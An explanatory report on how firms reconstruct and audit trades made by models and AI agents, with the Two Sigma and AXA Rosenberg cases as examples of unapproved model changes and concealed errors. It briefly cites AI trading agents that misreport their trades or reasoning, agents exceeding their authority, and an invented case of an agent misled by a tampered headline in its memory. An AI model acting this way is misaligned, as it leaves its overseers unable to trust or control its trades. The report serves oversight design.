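# Finding AI systems that trade or rebalance portfolios without an audit trail

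## How an investment decision becomes a trade and what record it leaves

Asset managers increasingly leave software to buy and sell shares, bonds and other securities with their clients' money. A firm can discover that one of its systems has been trading in client portfolios and that nobody in charge can explain what determined the trades. The trades are usually easy to find because brokers and custodian banks keep their own records, but there may be no record of why the system made them or whether anyone authorized them.

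AI agents make the problem more pressing. An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots, that plans steps and acts through software tools, with or without a person approving each action. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an overview from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists trade execution agents among the kinds its member firms are beginning to explore. A portfolio agent is an AI agent that decides or places trades for an investment portfolio. It is an unrecorded agent if it is missing from the firm's inventory of systems and leaves no record from which anyone could reconstruct its decisions.

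There is no publicly known case of a language-model agent secretly rebalancing portfolios inside a firm (buying and selling to bring a portfolio back to its target weights, or to new ones). The closest documented cases are older and involve conventional models. At the hedge fund manager Two Sigma, a researcher changed live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. At AXA Rosenberg, another quantitative manager, a model error stayed hidden from the chief executive. Evidence about agents comes from experiments and from surveys of banks and asset managers. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models trade Chinese shares and checked whether each trade was faithfully reported, supported by the available evidence and consistent with the account. Of 1,070 trading points, 73% had at least one gap. The experiment covered only agents under observation,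 so it doesn't show how many firms have an agent they haven't noticed.

### From data to the firm's books

An investment decision starts with data such as prices, current holdings, company accounts and news. A person or program uses the data to derive a signal, a forecast or measurement that gives a reason to change the portfolio. Signals help determine the target weights, the share of the portfolio that each asset should make up. Comparing the target weights with actual holdings gives a list of assets to buy and sell. A person or program then enters that list in the order management system, the software a firm uses to create, approve and track its orders.

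*Life Cycle of a Trade* (Botkin, Marzullo and colleagues, 2015) describes what happens next at an investment adviser. The trading desk removes accounts that are not allowed to hold the security, nets orders within the same account, combines orders across accounts and chooses brokers or venues. The AMF's *Typical STP Trade/Settlement Process*, an industry diagram, puts the order management system and a compliance function between the portfolio manager and the broker. The broker executes the order and reports fills, which are executed trades, or parts of them, as confirmed by the broker or venue. The desk divides the fills among client accounts, the clients' custodians settle the trades, and the accounting system updates the books.

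| Step | Usual record | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Copies of the prices, holdings and news, with arrival times | The firm's data team; the vendor has its own history |
| Signal | Model output or research note | Research team |
| Target weights | Portfolio construction file, committee minutes | Portfolio manager |
| Order | Ticket with security, quantity, order type and time | Trading desk |
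| Approval | Result of the compliance check, name of the approver | Compliance staff |
| Execution | Time-stamped messages to and from the market | Trading desk; broker and venue |
| Fill | Confirmation of price and quantity | Operations staff; broker |
| Books | Holdings and cash in each account | Accounting staff; custodian |

The right-hand column matters most in an investigation. Fills and holdings are recorded in at least two places, so the firm can reconcile them by comparing two independent records of the same activity and explaining every difference. A missing trade or a wrong quantity tends to surface within days. The signal, the target weights and the approval usually exist only inside the firm. If the firm didn't store them, no broker or custodian can supply a copy, and the daily reconciliation will still show no discrepancies.

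### A portfolio at 66/34

A hypothetical portfolio has a target of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Its rule requires the firm to restore the target if the share weight drifts more than five percentage points either way. Shares rise, and on the day of the check the portfolio is worth 100 million euros, with 66 million in shares and 34 million in bonds. The share weight is six points above target, so the firm must sell 6 million euros of shares and buy 6 million of bonds.

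Large fund managers use rules of this kind. *The rebalancing edge* (Zhang, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy at the US fund manager Vanguard with a threshold two percentage points from the target and a destination 1.75 points from it. When shares in a 60/40 portfolio reach 62%, the manager trades back to 61.75%. In a portfolio of 100 million euros, that means selling 250,000 euros of shares. Vanguard applies a threshold policy to its Target Retirement Funds (Vanguard, 2025). Because the threshold and destination are written down before the market moves, anyone who has the rule and the day's weights can work out what the trade should have been.

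An agent with more latitude could respond to the same 66/34 split in several ways. It might lower the share target to 55% and sell 11 million euros' worth of shares. It might keep the 60% target and sell 2 million on each of three days. It might keep all 66 million in shares and reduce the portfolio's exposure to the market by selling 6 million euros' worth of index futures contracts. Or it might decide to wait, which is also an investment decision but produces no order, so a search of the order system won't find it.

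A harder case for a reviewer is an agent that sells exactly 6 million because it read a news story as bad for shares. The ticket, fills and books may match those of the fixed rule line for line, and anyone who checks the trade against the written policy will conclude that the policy produced it. The difference appears only when the next news story leads the agent to sell at 61/39.

### What a reviewer can inspect afterwards

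To check a decision made by a fixed rule, the reviewer reads the rule and repeats the arithmetic. A statistical model estimates relationships from past data and turns them into forecasts or portfolio weights. Checking its decision takes more work because the reviewer needs the code, the fitted parameters and the input data, and may struggle to explain why a parameter has the value it has. But running the saved version again on the saved inputs should give the same portfolio weights.

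*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, identifies three assumptions behind this kind of review: people can inspect the written logic, the system's state is the firm's book, and a validated version behaves the same way on the same inputs until someone makes a controlled change. Agents weaken all three. An agent supplies a free-text explanation instead of written logic, and that explanation can misstate why it acted. It may carry its own memory between sessions, so something it stored on Monday shapes an order on Friday. The company hosting the underlying model can update it without telling the firm.

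Replay is therefore less conclusive for an agent. It means running a recorded decision again on identical inputs to see whether the same action results. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, tested replay on invented compliance alerts and data errors. Depending on the model and the task, 64% to 100% of cases ended in the same decision on every repeat. On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision in 84% of cases but its sequence of tool calls in only 26%. Given a negative trade price, it chose to quarantine the record three times but called the tool that alerts a person only once. The models are a year or more old and none of the tasks involved trading, so these percentages should not be applied to a portfolio agent. However, a portfolio agent probably can also repeat a decision without repeating the steps that led to it.

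The number of repeats also affects the result. Suppose each run is independent, and an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time and the same alternative otherwise. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs will all agree only about 43% of the time. An auditor therefore learns little from replaying a disputed order once and getting the same answer. Getting a different answer doesn't show that the stored record is false.

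### Complete order records with no reason in them

Record-keeping rules specify in detail what an order record must contain. In the UK, *COBS 11.5A Record keeping*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, lists 16 details to record for a client order or a decision to deal. They include the instrument, price, quantity and exact time, and identifiers for the trader and the algorithm responsible for the investment decision. The list does not include the reason for the decision. For EU retail funds, the European Commission's *Commission Directive 2010/43/EU* (2010) requires a record sufficient to reconstruct the order and the executed transaction. It requires reasons only when someone revokes an order.

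A firm can fill in every one of these fields for the 11 million euro sale and still be unable to explain it. The fields are only slightly better at showing whether the sale was authorized. A trader's identifier names the person responsible, but it doesn't prove that this person saw the order or that the mandate allowed a 55% target. If the agent logs in with the trading desk's service credential (a key or account that lets software, rather than a person, into a system), the order may look like the desk's own work.

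Order tickets generally don't contain the reasons for human decisions either. In *When the machine moves the money*, an opinion column, the industry chief executive Breyer observes that the reasoning behind investment decisions is mostly spoken, in client meetings and investment committees. A reviewer can still question the people who attended separately, and can often check minutes and emails. An agent questioned weeks later generates new text, possibly from an updated model that no longer has the original inputs. The firm therefore has to store an agent's reasoning at the time of the decision, because it can't rely on recovering it through later questioning.

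### Unknown systems, unknown powers, unexplained decisions

Executives who say they did not know what a system was doing may be describing quite different failures. If the 11 million euro sale has gone through, for example, the type of failure may depend on what the investment committee knew.

Perhaps an analyst has connected an agent to the desk's account without leadership's knowledge, and the committee believes that the five-point rule is still running. An algorithm inventory would have given someone a chance to notice. This is a maintained list of the firm's models, algorithms and agents that records the owner, purpose, permissions and status of each.

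In another case, the committee approved the agent to carry out the rule, but nobody established whether it was also allowed to change the target. Leadership then knows about the system but not what it may do, and login rights do not settle that. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) point out in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* that an agent with permission to use a system can still propose an impermissible amount or venue. They argue for a separate check on each proposed transaction, outside the language model.

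The committee may instead have approved the agent and let it set the share weight anywhere between 50% and 70%. The agent then had the authority to make the sale, and everyone knows it did, but nobody can reconstruct why it chose 55%.

The order ticket could be identical in all of these situations. Ruppert lists seven risks of AI agents, including agents that exceed their intended authority and multi-step reasoning that people cannot trace. For both, Ruppert assumes that the firm knows it has an agent. An unrecorded agent is worse because the firm does not know it exists and, even after finding it, cannot reconstruct its decisions.

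The CFA Institute blog post *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) argues that once systems act by themselves, the real decision is the design of the system, so the firm should justify thresholds and constraints more than individual trades. This works well for the five-point band, where the design determines the trade, but less well for the agent with a range of 50% to 70%. That range spans 20 million euros of shares in this portfolio, and a sound reason for granting it does not explain why the agent made a particular choice within it.

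### The decision record and the people who check it

An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets someone other than the decision-maker establish what was done, by whom, when and on what authority. The part that covers a single decision is the decision record. Ren and colleagues give it five elements, which for the 11 million euro sale would look like this:

1. Time-stamped inputs: the prices and holdings behind the 66/34 split, and any news the agent read, with sources and arrival times.
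2. Stated reasoning: the agent's explanation for lowering the target to 55%, which the firm keeps as a claim to test.
3. Model version and configuration: the model, instructions and settings in force at that moment.
4. The link from intent to order: the proposal to sell 11 million, the result of the check against the mandate, and the numbers of the resulting orders.
5. Human intervention: who approved, changed or overrode the order, or an entry showing that nobody did.

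In an invented example from the same survey, a trading agent reads a tampered headline about an upgrade of Nvidia's shares and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares on the third day and orders 1,000 more on the fifth, of which the broker fills 800. The agent's own book then shows 3,000 shares, while the broker's statement shows 2,800. Ordinary reconciliation reveals the 200-share discrepancy but not the tampered headline, because the 2,800 shares are real and correctly booked. A reviewer also needs the stored inputs and the link between the belief and each order to trace the trades back to the headline.

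None of the studies that Ren and colleagues classified recorded all five elements, and the closest recorded three. These classifications are provisional because a single coder assigned them, often from summaries. The studies were also research projects, which have less reason than regulated firms to document approvals.

Financial firms commonly divide checking among three lines of defence. The first is the business that takes the risk. For an AI agent, this is the portfolio team that runs it, which has to register the agent, limit it and keep its records. The second line, risk and compliance staff, tests whether the agent's behaviour matches its approval. The third, internal audit, examines whether the other two did their work. Risk staff and auditors usually start from the list of systems that the business has given them, so their checks depend on that list being complete.

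Gong and colleagues recognise this limit in their own design, which produces a replayable record of every transaction that passes through it. These records do not prove that no activity takes place outside the system, and the design relies on independent functions to test whether the set of recorded decisions is complete. To find an unrecorded agent, the tester has to start from the trades and try to trace each one to a known person, rule or system.

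## Two Sigma: live trading models changed without approval

A modeler at Two Sigma changed the settings of some of the firm's forecasting models after their release, so for 21 months the firm traded partly on forecasts it had not approved. An investigator who traced each trade back to a known system would have found nothing missing, because the firm had built, approved and released the models behind the trades.

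In January 2025, the US securities regulator announced settled charges against Two Sigma's two advisory businesses (SEC, 2025). Its order found that they had breached their duty to clients by failing to address known weaknesses in their models, and had also failed in compliance and supervision. Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court has tested them.

### Secure code, editable parameters

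Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*, a trade-press summary of the order, describes how the firm stored its models. The code for live trading was kept in a secure file called the Jar, which only the engineering team could update. The code also needed parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns data into forecasts. As the models came to need more parameters, researchers began keeping them in a separate database called celFS, which they connected to the code in the Jar. Researchers and various other employees could read and edit celFS, so any of them could change how a live model behaved without editing its code or asking for approval.

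The modeler changed what the SEC calls decorrelation parameters. A firm that runs many models combines their forecasts, and if two models respond to the same information, the combination counts it twice. A decorrelation parameter controls how much of that overlap the firm removes. According to the SEC, the overlap could lead Two Sigma to buy or sell more or less of a security than it intended.

In a simplified, invented example, a firm has two models. It subtracts half of model A's forecast from model B's, so the decorrelation parameter is 0.5, and adds the result to model A's forecast. It then holds $1 million of a stock for each percentage point of the combined forecast.

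| Share | Model A | Model B, unadjusted | Combined, parameter at 0.5 | Combined, parameter at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +2% | +3% | +4% | +5% |
| Y | −2% | +1% | 0% | −1% |

With the approved parameter, the firm buys 4 million dollars of share X and does not trade share Y. With the parameter at zero, it buys 5 million of X and sells 1 million of Y short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The code and both models' unadjusted forecasts are the same in each case, so the edited parameter alone accounts for the larger position in X and the new one in Y.

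The edit also makes model B look more valuable than it is, because B now gets credit for information that A already supplied. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), which summarizes a later complaint against the modeler, Jian Wu, contains a similar allegation that Wu changed the models so that they effectively replicated other models' forecasts, then told Two Sigma that the models produced unique forecasts.

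### Four years of warnings

The SEC found that employees had recognized the weakness by March 2019 and that some had alerted senior management early that year. Various people and groups, including one of the firm's co-founders, proposed solutions but could not agree on one. The subject came up several more times, and in January 2022 a senior engineer wrote that it was "dangerous to allow this" and that efforts were under way to limit write access to data engineers. By then Wu had been changing parameters for about two months.

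An employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models, and staff restored them before the market opened. The accident finally prompted Two Sigma, in June 2022, to limit write access to certain engineers and require everyone else to submit a written request, or ticket, for each change.

The new procedure stopped direct changes to the models but left the changes made through tickets largely unexamined. Wu submitted the required tickets and, the SEC found, knew they "would not be substantively reviewed or questioned". He changed fourteen live models over 21 months, and about fourteen of those months came after the new procedure was introduced.

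The firm began monitoring celFS only in August 2023 and identified the alterations that month, which suggests that earlier monitoring would also have worked. It is unclear from Global Trading's account whether routine monitoring exposed the changes or an existing suspicion led the firm to start looking. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) attributes Wu's downfall to an anonymous social media post from January 2023. The post showed a modeler's pay climbing to $23.5 million, and people in the industry guessed that its author worked at Two Sigma. It may have drawn attention to Wu, but the newspaper doesn't show that anyone at the firm acted on it, and the changes continued for another seven months.

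The dates in press accounts differ partly because they refer to different events. Two Sigma left the weakness open for more than four years after the first warnings, but the changes at issue ran from November 2021 to August 2023. Levine (2023), writing in *Two Sigma Had a Rogue Calibrator* before the regulator had published its findings, described the changes as having taken place "over the past year". Accounts of Wu's departure also differ. Prosecutors say Wu was dismissed in 2024, while other reports date the end of Wu's employment to August 2023. West Side Spirit reports a suspension in August 2023, which would explain both dates.

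The chief executive in the AXA Rosenberg case did not know about a model error, but senior managers at Two Sigma had heard about the problem years before it cost clients money. They had not decided who would fix it. Wu later blamed a feud between the two co-founders. The firm had told regulators in March 2023 that the dispute was affecting employees' ability to do key research and engineering work. That makes Wu's explanation plausible, though it doesn't prove that the feud delayed this repair.

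### Gains for some clients, losses for others

The SEC found that the changes led Two Sigma to make investment decisions it would not otherwise have made. As a result, some client funds and separately managed accounts underperformed by $165 million, and others overperformed by more than $400 million. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million during the investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, split equally between its two advisory businesses.

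According to The Wealth Advisor's *Two Sigma Faces SEC Scrutiny Over Rogue Researcher WSJ Says*, the Wall Street Journal reported slightly different figures in 2023. It gave gains of $450 million and losses of $170 million, citing investor letters and people familiar with the matter. The regulator's figures are better to use because they came later, after an investigation.

Clients as a group came out ahead on either set of figures, by at least 235 million dollars on the SEC's. Levine noted at the time that the 450 million dollars in gains exceeded the 170 million in losses. But the gains and losses did not all go to the same people. An adviser owes a duty to each client, and one fund's gain does not repay another fund's loss. The Journal also reported that the gains arose in funds where Two Sigma's employees invest alongside outsiders, while clients bore most of the losses. Netting the two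 would therefore have set employees' gains against clients' losses.

Even the clients who gained had taken risks that nobody at the firm had chosen for them. The SEC's complaint against Wu alleges that Two Sigma bought and sold securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies. In the invented example, the extra 1 million dollars of share X increases both the profit if the share rises and the loss if it falls, so a profitable year shows only that the price rose. Gains may also have made discovery less likely, since managers have less reason to investigate models that seem to be doing well.

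The order also found that Two Sigma broke the SEC's whistleblower protection rule by discouraging people from contacting the authorities. Between 2019 and 2024, the firm asked departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency, and their payments and benefits after leaving could depend on that statement. The SEC did not find that anyone held back a report about celFS. But employees had identified the weakness in celFS long before any system detected a change, so a firm that discourages reports may lose one of its better sources of warning.

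### The case against the modeler

Wu disputes the firm's version. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) describes a December 2023 court petition in which Wu asked for the names of employees who had spoken to investors and journalists, so that he could sue them for defamation. In the petition, he denied responsibility for the losses and blamed "abysmally weak controls". He also said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval, and a lawyer for Wu said that Two Sigma had no policy covering such changes. The court disposed of the petition in March 2024.

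The SEC's findings partly support this defence. If a firm has no written procedure for changing parameters, it is harder to tell which changes are unauthorized, and an investigator may find that many other researchers have done the same. But the later charges go beyond missing approvals and allege that Wu misled the firm about what the models did and was paid for it.

On 11 September 2025 the SEC sued Wu for fraud, seeking the return of the gains, a civil penalty and a bar from the advisory industry. The same day, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment with one count each of money laundering, securities fraud and wire fraud. Wu could face up to 20 years in prison on each count. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes two allegations that matter for designing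 controls. Wu allegedly tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release, and allegedly changed the parameters again when the firm uncovered the scheme, to hide the earlier changes. If so, a snapshot of the database taken after the discovery would have been misleading, and the firm would have needed a history of every edit.

All of these claims remain allegations. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges, and no arrest or verdict appears to have been reported since.

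Wu's alleged motive was pay, which his petition put at $4.2 million for 2020, $2.8 million for 2021 and about $23 million for 2022. An eightfold rise in one year doesn't prove misconduct, but it would have been a simple reason to check whether the models behind it still matched the versions the firm had approved.

### Which control would have caught it first

Restricting write access in 2019, when staff first raised the problem, would have blocked the direct edits but probably wouldn't have stopped the scheme. When Two Sigma did restrict access, Wu used the ticket system instead, and engineers with legitimate access could make the requested changes.

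Requiring approval for each change helps only if the review is good. To judge a change to a decorrelation parameter, a reviewer would have to run the model with the old and new values on the same data. In the invented example, this would show model B's forecasts moving closer to model A's, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that B produces something new. The reviewer should also choose the test data, because Wu allegedly used misleading data sets. This work takes a skilled person whose pay does not depend on the result, and such people are expensive.

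A daily comparison of live and approved settings needs less judgement. It could work as follows:

1. When the firm approves a model, someone outside the research team saves a copy of its code and parameters where the model's builders cannot edit it.
2. Before the market opens each day, a program reads the values that the live system has actually loaded.
3. The program compares them with the saved copy and looks for an approved request behind every difference.
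4. If it finds a difference without one, the model goes back to its last approved values or stops trading until someone has explained the change.

For the invented firm, the program would find 0 where the approved copy has 0.5 and raise an alert before the first order in share Y. At Two Sigma, this check would have flagged a direct edit by the next trading day, in November 2021. It would not have flagged a change made through the ticket system if the firm treated a completed ticket as approval. A second comparison, with the version the firm originally released, would at least show how far a model had moved through a series of small approved changes. Some models re-estimate their parameters every day, so the firm would have to approve a procedure and a permitted range for them instead of fixed values.

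Monitoring investment returns would have taken far longer to reveal the changes. Analysts often measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above cash divided by the volatility of that return. After T years of data, the estimate has a standard error of roughly 1/√T, so a shift of 0.5 in the true ratio takes about 16 years to reach two standard errors. At Two Sigma, the results also looked good for many funds.

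The overlap between forecasts is much easier to measure. If two models each forecast 2,000 independent shares, the correlation between their forecasts has a standard error of about 0.02 on a single day, so a jump from 0.1 to 0.3 would be obvious. Real shares move together, so the true error is larger, but a jump of that size would probably still stand out.

| Control | Direct edits, from November 2021 | Ticketed changes, from June 2022 |
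|---|---|---|
| Restricted write access | Blocks them | No effect |
| Approval for each change | Works if there is no other way to edit the database | Works if the reviewer tests the effect |
| Daily comparison with approved settings | Alert by the next trading day | No alert if a ticket counts as approval |
| Monitoring of returns | Could take years | Could take years |
| Monitoring of overlap between forecasts | Probably within days | Probably within days |

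The daily comparison would therefore probably have raised the first alarm. But if that had been the only control installed in 2021, Wu might have started making his changes through the ticket system sooner. Catching them there would have required a reviewer who ran the model, or a measure of overlap. These are inferences from the reported sequence of events, and nobody has tested them on Two Sigma's data.

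### The same weakness in an AI agent

A firm can make the same mistake with an AI agent if it approves the software but lets people freely edit the material that determines the agent's behaviour. The most obvious example is the prompt, the language model's written instructions. A prompt on a settings page that the whole portfolio team can edit is as exposed as the parameters in celFS. In the 66/34 portfolio, someone could replace "restore the 60% target" with "keep shares between 50% and 70%". The agent might then sell 11 million euros of shares instead of 6 million, even though the software, the model and the service credential had not changed.

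A daily comparison would easily catch this edit, because a program can detect a single changed character in a prompt. Reviewing the edit is harder than reviewing a parameter change. A reviewer can calculate the exact effect of moving a number from 0.5 to 0, but has to run the agent many times on the same cases to estimate the effect of adding "be cautious before earnings announcements".

The comparison also works for the list of tools an agent may use and each tool's permissions. It won't detect that a tool with the same name has started returning different data, or that the company hosting the language model has updated it without renaming it. The firm could look for such model updates by rerunning a fixed set of test cases.

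An agent's memory is the hardest part to check because it is supposed to change. Comparing it with an approved copy would raise an alert every day, and staff would soon ignore the alerts. The firm can keep the mandate and the trading limits outside the memory, where the agent cannot edit them, and record the source of each new memory entry. The tampered Nvidia headline, for instance, got into the agent's memory without anybody editing a setting.

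A person made the changes at Two Sigma. Wu allegedly had a financial motive, understood how the ticket system worked and took steps to avoid detection. The case is therefore not evidence that an AI agent would rewrite its own instructions or hide having done so. A firm can suspend a modeler, and prosecutors can charge one, but these threats influence an AI agent only through the people who configure and supervise it.

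Two Sigma also knew that all fourteen models existed. An algorithm inventory listing them would have helped only if it had recorded each model's approved settings and someone had compared those with the live settings. This check cannot find an unrecorded agent, because there are no approved settings to compare.

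## AXA Rosenberg: a model error hidden from the chief executive

From April 2007 until the autumn of 2009, a programming mistake disabled much of the risk control in the model that AXA Rosenberg used to choose shares. The firm, a Californian subsidiary of the French insurer AXA, managed money for pension funds and other institutions. An employee found the mistake in June 2009, but the co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, told staff to keep quiet about it, and the group's chief executive did not learn of it until five months later.

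Most of the public evidence comes from two settled SEC orders from 2011. The *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* covers the parent group, its US adviser and the research centre that built the model. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* covers Rosenberg, who wrote the original model, chaired the group and owned or controlled 21% of it. Neither the companies nor Rosenberg admitted or denied the findings.

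### How the risk model and the optimizer worked together

The model had three parts and made investment decisions largely without human involvement. The alpha model evaluated companies by their earnings and valuation. The risk model estimated risks specific to one company and common factor risks, which affect many companies because they share an industry, a country or a characteristic such as a high price relative to earnings. The optimizer balanced the two models' results and recommended a portfolio for each client, measured against a benchmark such as the S&P 500.

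Optimizers of this kind go back to work by the economist Harry Markowitz in 1952. *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* (Boyd, Johansson and colleagues, 2024) describes a popular version, in which the program looks for the portfolio with the highest expected return after subtracting a penalty for risk. The penalty is the variance of the return (its volatility squared) multiplied by a number that reflects how much the investor dislikes risk.

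Suppose, in an invented example, that the alpha model expects energy shares to beat the benchmark by 2% a year, with a volatility of 20% in the gap between them. If the portfolio holds an extra fraction w in energy, it gains 2w in expected return and takes on 20w of volatility, both in per cent. With a risk aversion of 0.05, the score is 2w − 0.05 × (20w)², or 2w − 20w². The score is highest when w is 0.05, so the optimizer sets the energy holding five percentage points above the benchmark's.

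Now suppose the risk model sends the volatility as a decimal, 0.20, and the optimizer reads it as 0.20%. The penalty becomes 10,000 times too small, and the best value of w rises to 500, or 500 times the value of the portfolio. In practice, the optimizer will buy energy shares until it reaches another limit. If that limit is 15 points above the benchmark, the portfolio ends up with three times the intended extra holding.

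AXA Rosenberg's error was of this type. Some parts of the risk model sent decimals and others sent percentages. The optimizer was supposed to convert the decimals, but it didn't because two programmers who linked the parts made a mistake in its code. BLB&G's *In re AXA Rosenberg Investor Litigation*, a case summary from a law firm that represented investors, reports that the error affected more than 54 factors. The SEC did not publish the optimizer's formula, so the figure of 10,000 applies only to the example.

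The findings mention only common factor risks. If the optimizer still took company-specific risk into account, it would have kept spreading money across many companies without limiting how many were in the same industry. A portfolio of 50 energy companies can look well diversified in a list of holdings. Such concentration fits clients' complaints about too much exposure to particular industries.

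The research centre tested the new risk model before its release, but nobody independent checked the programmers' work, and the simulations missed the error. Stempel (2011), reporting for Reuters, cites court papers that date the error to January 2007. The SEC gives April 2007, when the new version went into use, so both dates may be right.

### Who knew, and when

An employee found the error after noticing unexpected results while comparing a newer version of the risk model with the existing one. The employee wanted to fix it immediately, but Rosenberg wanted to wait for the new version. He told the staff who knew to keep quiet, and when the employee asked whether to tell the group's chief investment officer, he said no.

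| Date | Who learned of the error | How |
|---|---|---|
| Late June 2009 | Rosenberg, the research centre's director and a few staff | The employee presented the finding |
| Early September 2009 | A London team testing the model | Research staff admitted the error |
| Late November 2009 | The group's chief executive | A research employee came forward |
| 31 March 2010 | SEC examiners | The firm told them on the day they arrived |
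| 15 April 2010 | Clients | The firm wrote to them |

The London team, which reported to the chief investment officer, had been testing the model since at least the beginning of 2009 because clients had complained. By August it was close to finding the error. Some other senior officers also knew about the error by September, but they did not tell the chief executive or clients.

On 24 September the investment committee approved a change to the risk model that repaired the error, but some members did not know the error existed. Minutes of such a meeting could record a properly approved change without the reason for it. At a board meeting in early October, a director asked Rosenberg, the co-founder, about the model's poor performance. Rosenberg denied knowing of any significant mistakes and added that, if there had been any, the firm would not repeat them.

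The firm corrected the error in its US portfolios in September and in the rest by early November, so the chief executive learned of it only after staff had fixed it. The firm then took another four and a half months to tell clients. It began an internal investigation in late December, finished it in mid-March and informed the SEC only after examiners had announced a visit. Rosenberg's instruction explains the silence up to November but not the later delay.

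### Testing the market volatility explanation

In July 2009 the firm told a client that market volatility had caused the model's underperformance. In August it told another that the controls on common factor risks were working. The July explanation was probably partly true, since the SEC attributed only some of the underperformance to the error and the period included the 2008 financial crisis. But it was misleading because it left out the error, which the firm's own staff had found.

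An independent reader could have tested it by breaking the return down by source. CFA Institute's *Using Multifactor Models* lists this kind of attribution as one use of models that measure a portfolio's exposure to common factors. Suppose energy shares trail the benchmark by 6% in one month. The invented portfolio, with 15 extra points in energy, loses 0.9% against the benchmark. With the intended five extra points, it would have lost 0.3%. Market movements and the approved strategy account for that 0.3%, and the error for the other 0.6%.

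Anyone with the client's holdings and the benchmark can calculate the 0.9%. Splitting it requires records of the risk model's output, the values the optimizer loaded, the version of the code and the client's limits. The first two might be enough to expose the fault, because a reader would see that the optimizer had loaded the risk model's decimal without converting it.

Clients could see from their portfolios that something was wrong, but they could not check the cause. Only a small group of long-serving staff under Rosenberg, none with compliance duties, had full access to the code. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's enforcement director, said that quantitative managers often isolate their models from compliance and risk staff to protect trade secrets, according to *AXA Rosenberg Paying $242M To Settle Case On Code*, an Associated Press report published by CBS News.

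### How much each client lost

In April 2010 the firm told clients that the error's effect on performance was extremely difficult to determine, according to Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program*. It later hired Cornerstone Research, an economic consultancy, to calculate the losses. For each month, Cornerstone estimated how much common factor risk the error might have added to each account and how that exposure affected the return. It then applied the result to the money in the account and carried the resulting amount forward as if the client had reinvested it.

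The same method works on the energy example. The error adds ten points to the energy holding, and the invented figures cover three months.

| Month | Energy shares against the benchmark | Effect of the extra ten points | Actual return | Return without the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6% | −0.6% | −2.0% | −1.4% |
| 2 | +2% | +0.2% | +1.0% | +0.8% |
| 3 | −5% | −0.5% | −1.5% | −1.0% |

A client who invests $100 million for all three months finishes with $97.5 million instead of $98.4 million, a loss of about $900,000. A client who invests the same amount only in the third month loses $500,000 because of the error, and one who invests only in the second month gains $200,000 from it. The firm owes the first two clients a total of $1.4 million, and it can't use the third client's gain to reduce that.

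Custodians' records confirm that the portfolio held 15 extra points in energy, but the five it should have held aren't recorded anywhere. To find that number, the firm has to run the corrected model on the original data, with each client's benchmark and limits. It has to run the months in order, because trading costs make each month's portfolio depend on the one before. If the correct model would have held eight extra points instead of five, the first client's loss falls from about $900,000 to $630,000.

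Cornerstone put the total at $216,806,864 across 608 of the group's 1,421 client portfolios, or about $357,000 per affected portfolio. The firm repaid that amount and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted what the SEC (2011) called a lifetime bar from the securities industry.

Some investors thought the compensation too low. Charette's *The $242 Million Software Error* cites a lawsuit in which a retirement fund for Guam's government called the compensation "wholly insufficient". AXA Rosenberg and its co-founder settled the investors' combined case for another $65 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement doesn't show that Cornerstone's estimate was wrong, partly because the investors had also asked for the return of fees.

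The calculation would be harder with some AI agents. If the 66/34 portfolio has a fixed rule, the firm knows that it should have sold 6 million euros of shares instead of 11 million. But if the agent may choose any share weight between 50% and 70%, there is no single correct trade to compare with, and a repaired agent may choose differently each time it runs. The firm could use the average of many runs or the midpoint of the range, though a client who lost money could reasonably dispute either. The firm would do better to agree on the method with clients before the agent starts trading.

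### Why better logs would not have been enough

The error went unnoticed for about 26 months and stayed in some portfolios for another three to five months after staff found it. Better records could have shortened the first period. If someone outside the programming team had compared the risk model's output with the values in the optimizer, they could have found the missing conversion soon after the release.

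After June 2009, the people responsible for the model would have learned nothing new from more logging. They knew what the error was and how to fix it, and one of them had proposed fixing it immediately. The information did not reach the chief executive because the most powerful person among them had told the others not to pass it on.

The firm already had a written rule that staff must report a breakdown in risk controls to the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel if it caused a loss of $25,000 or could cause one of $100,000. But following the rule meant defying the group's chairman, who had invented the model. The SEC (2012) said a senior executive had argued for telling the chief executive. It declined to charge that executive, mainly because the executive had helped investigators.

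The London team could pursue the question because it had its own reporting line and its own reason to test the model. The inquiry still took most of a year, and the team needed the research centre's staff to confirm the error. An independent team can work faster if it has full access to the code from the start.

The SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018) describes a later case with a different kind of concealment. An inexperienced junior analyst had built investment models that contained many errors. When two of the firms involved learned of the errors, they stopped using the models without telling investors, who still believed the models were guiding their investments. An algorithm inventory can be wrong in the same way if it lists a system that no longer makes the decisions.

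### A new reporting line and an outside reviewer

The settlement required the research centre's director to report to the group's chief executive and brought the centre under all of the group's internal controls. The chief compliance officer had to immediately report serious breaches to the chief executive and the board. Employees also got an anonymous way to report problems to a new compliance committee, which would meet every quarter until at least 2015.

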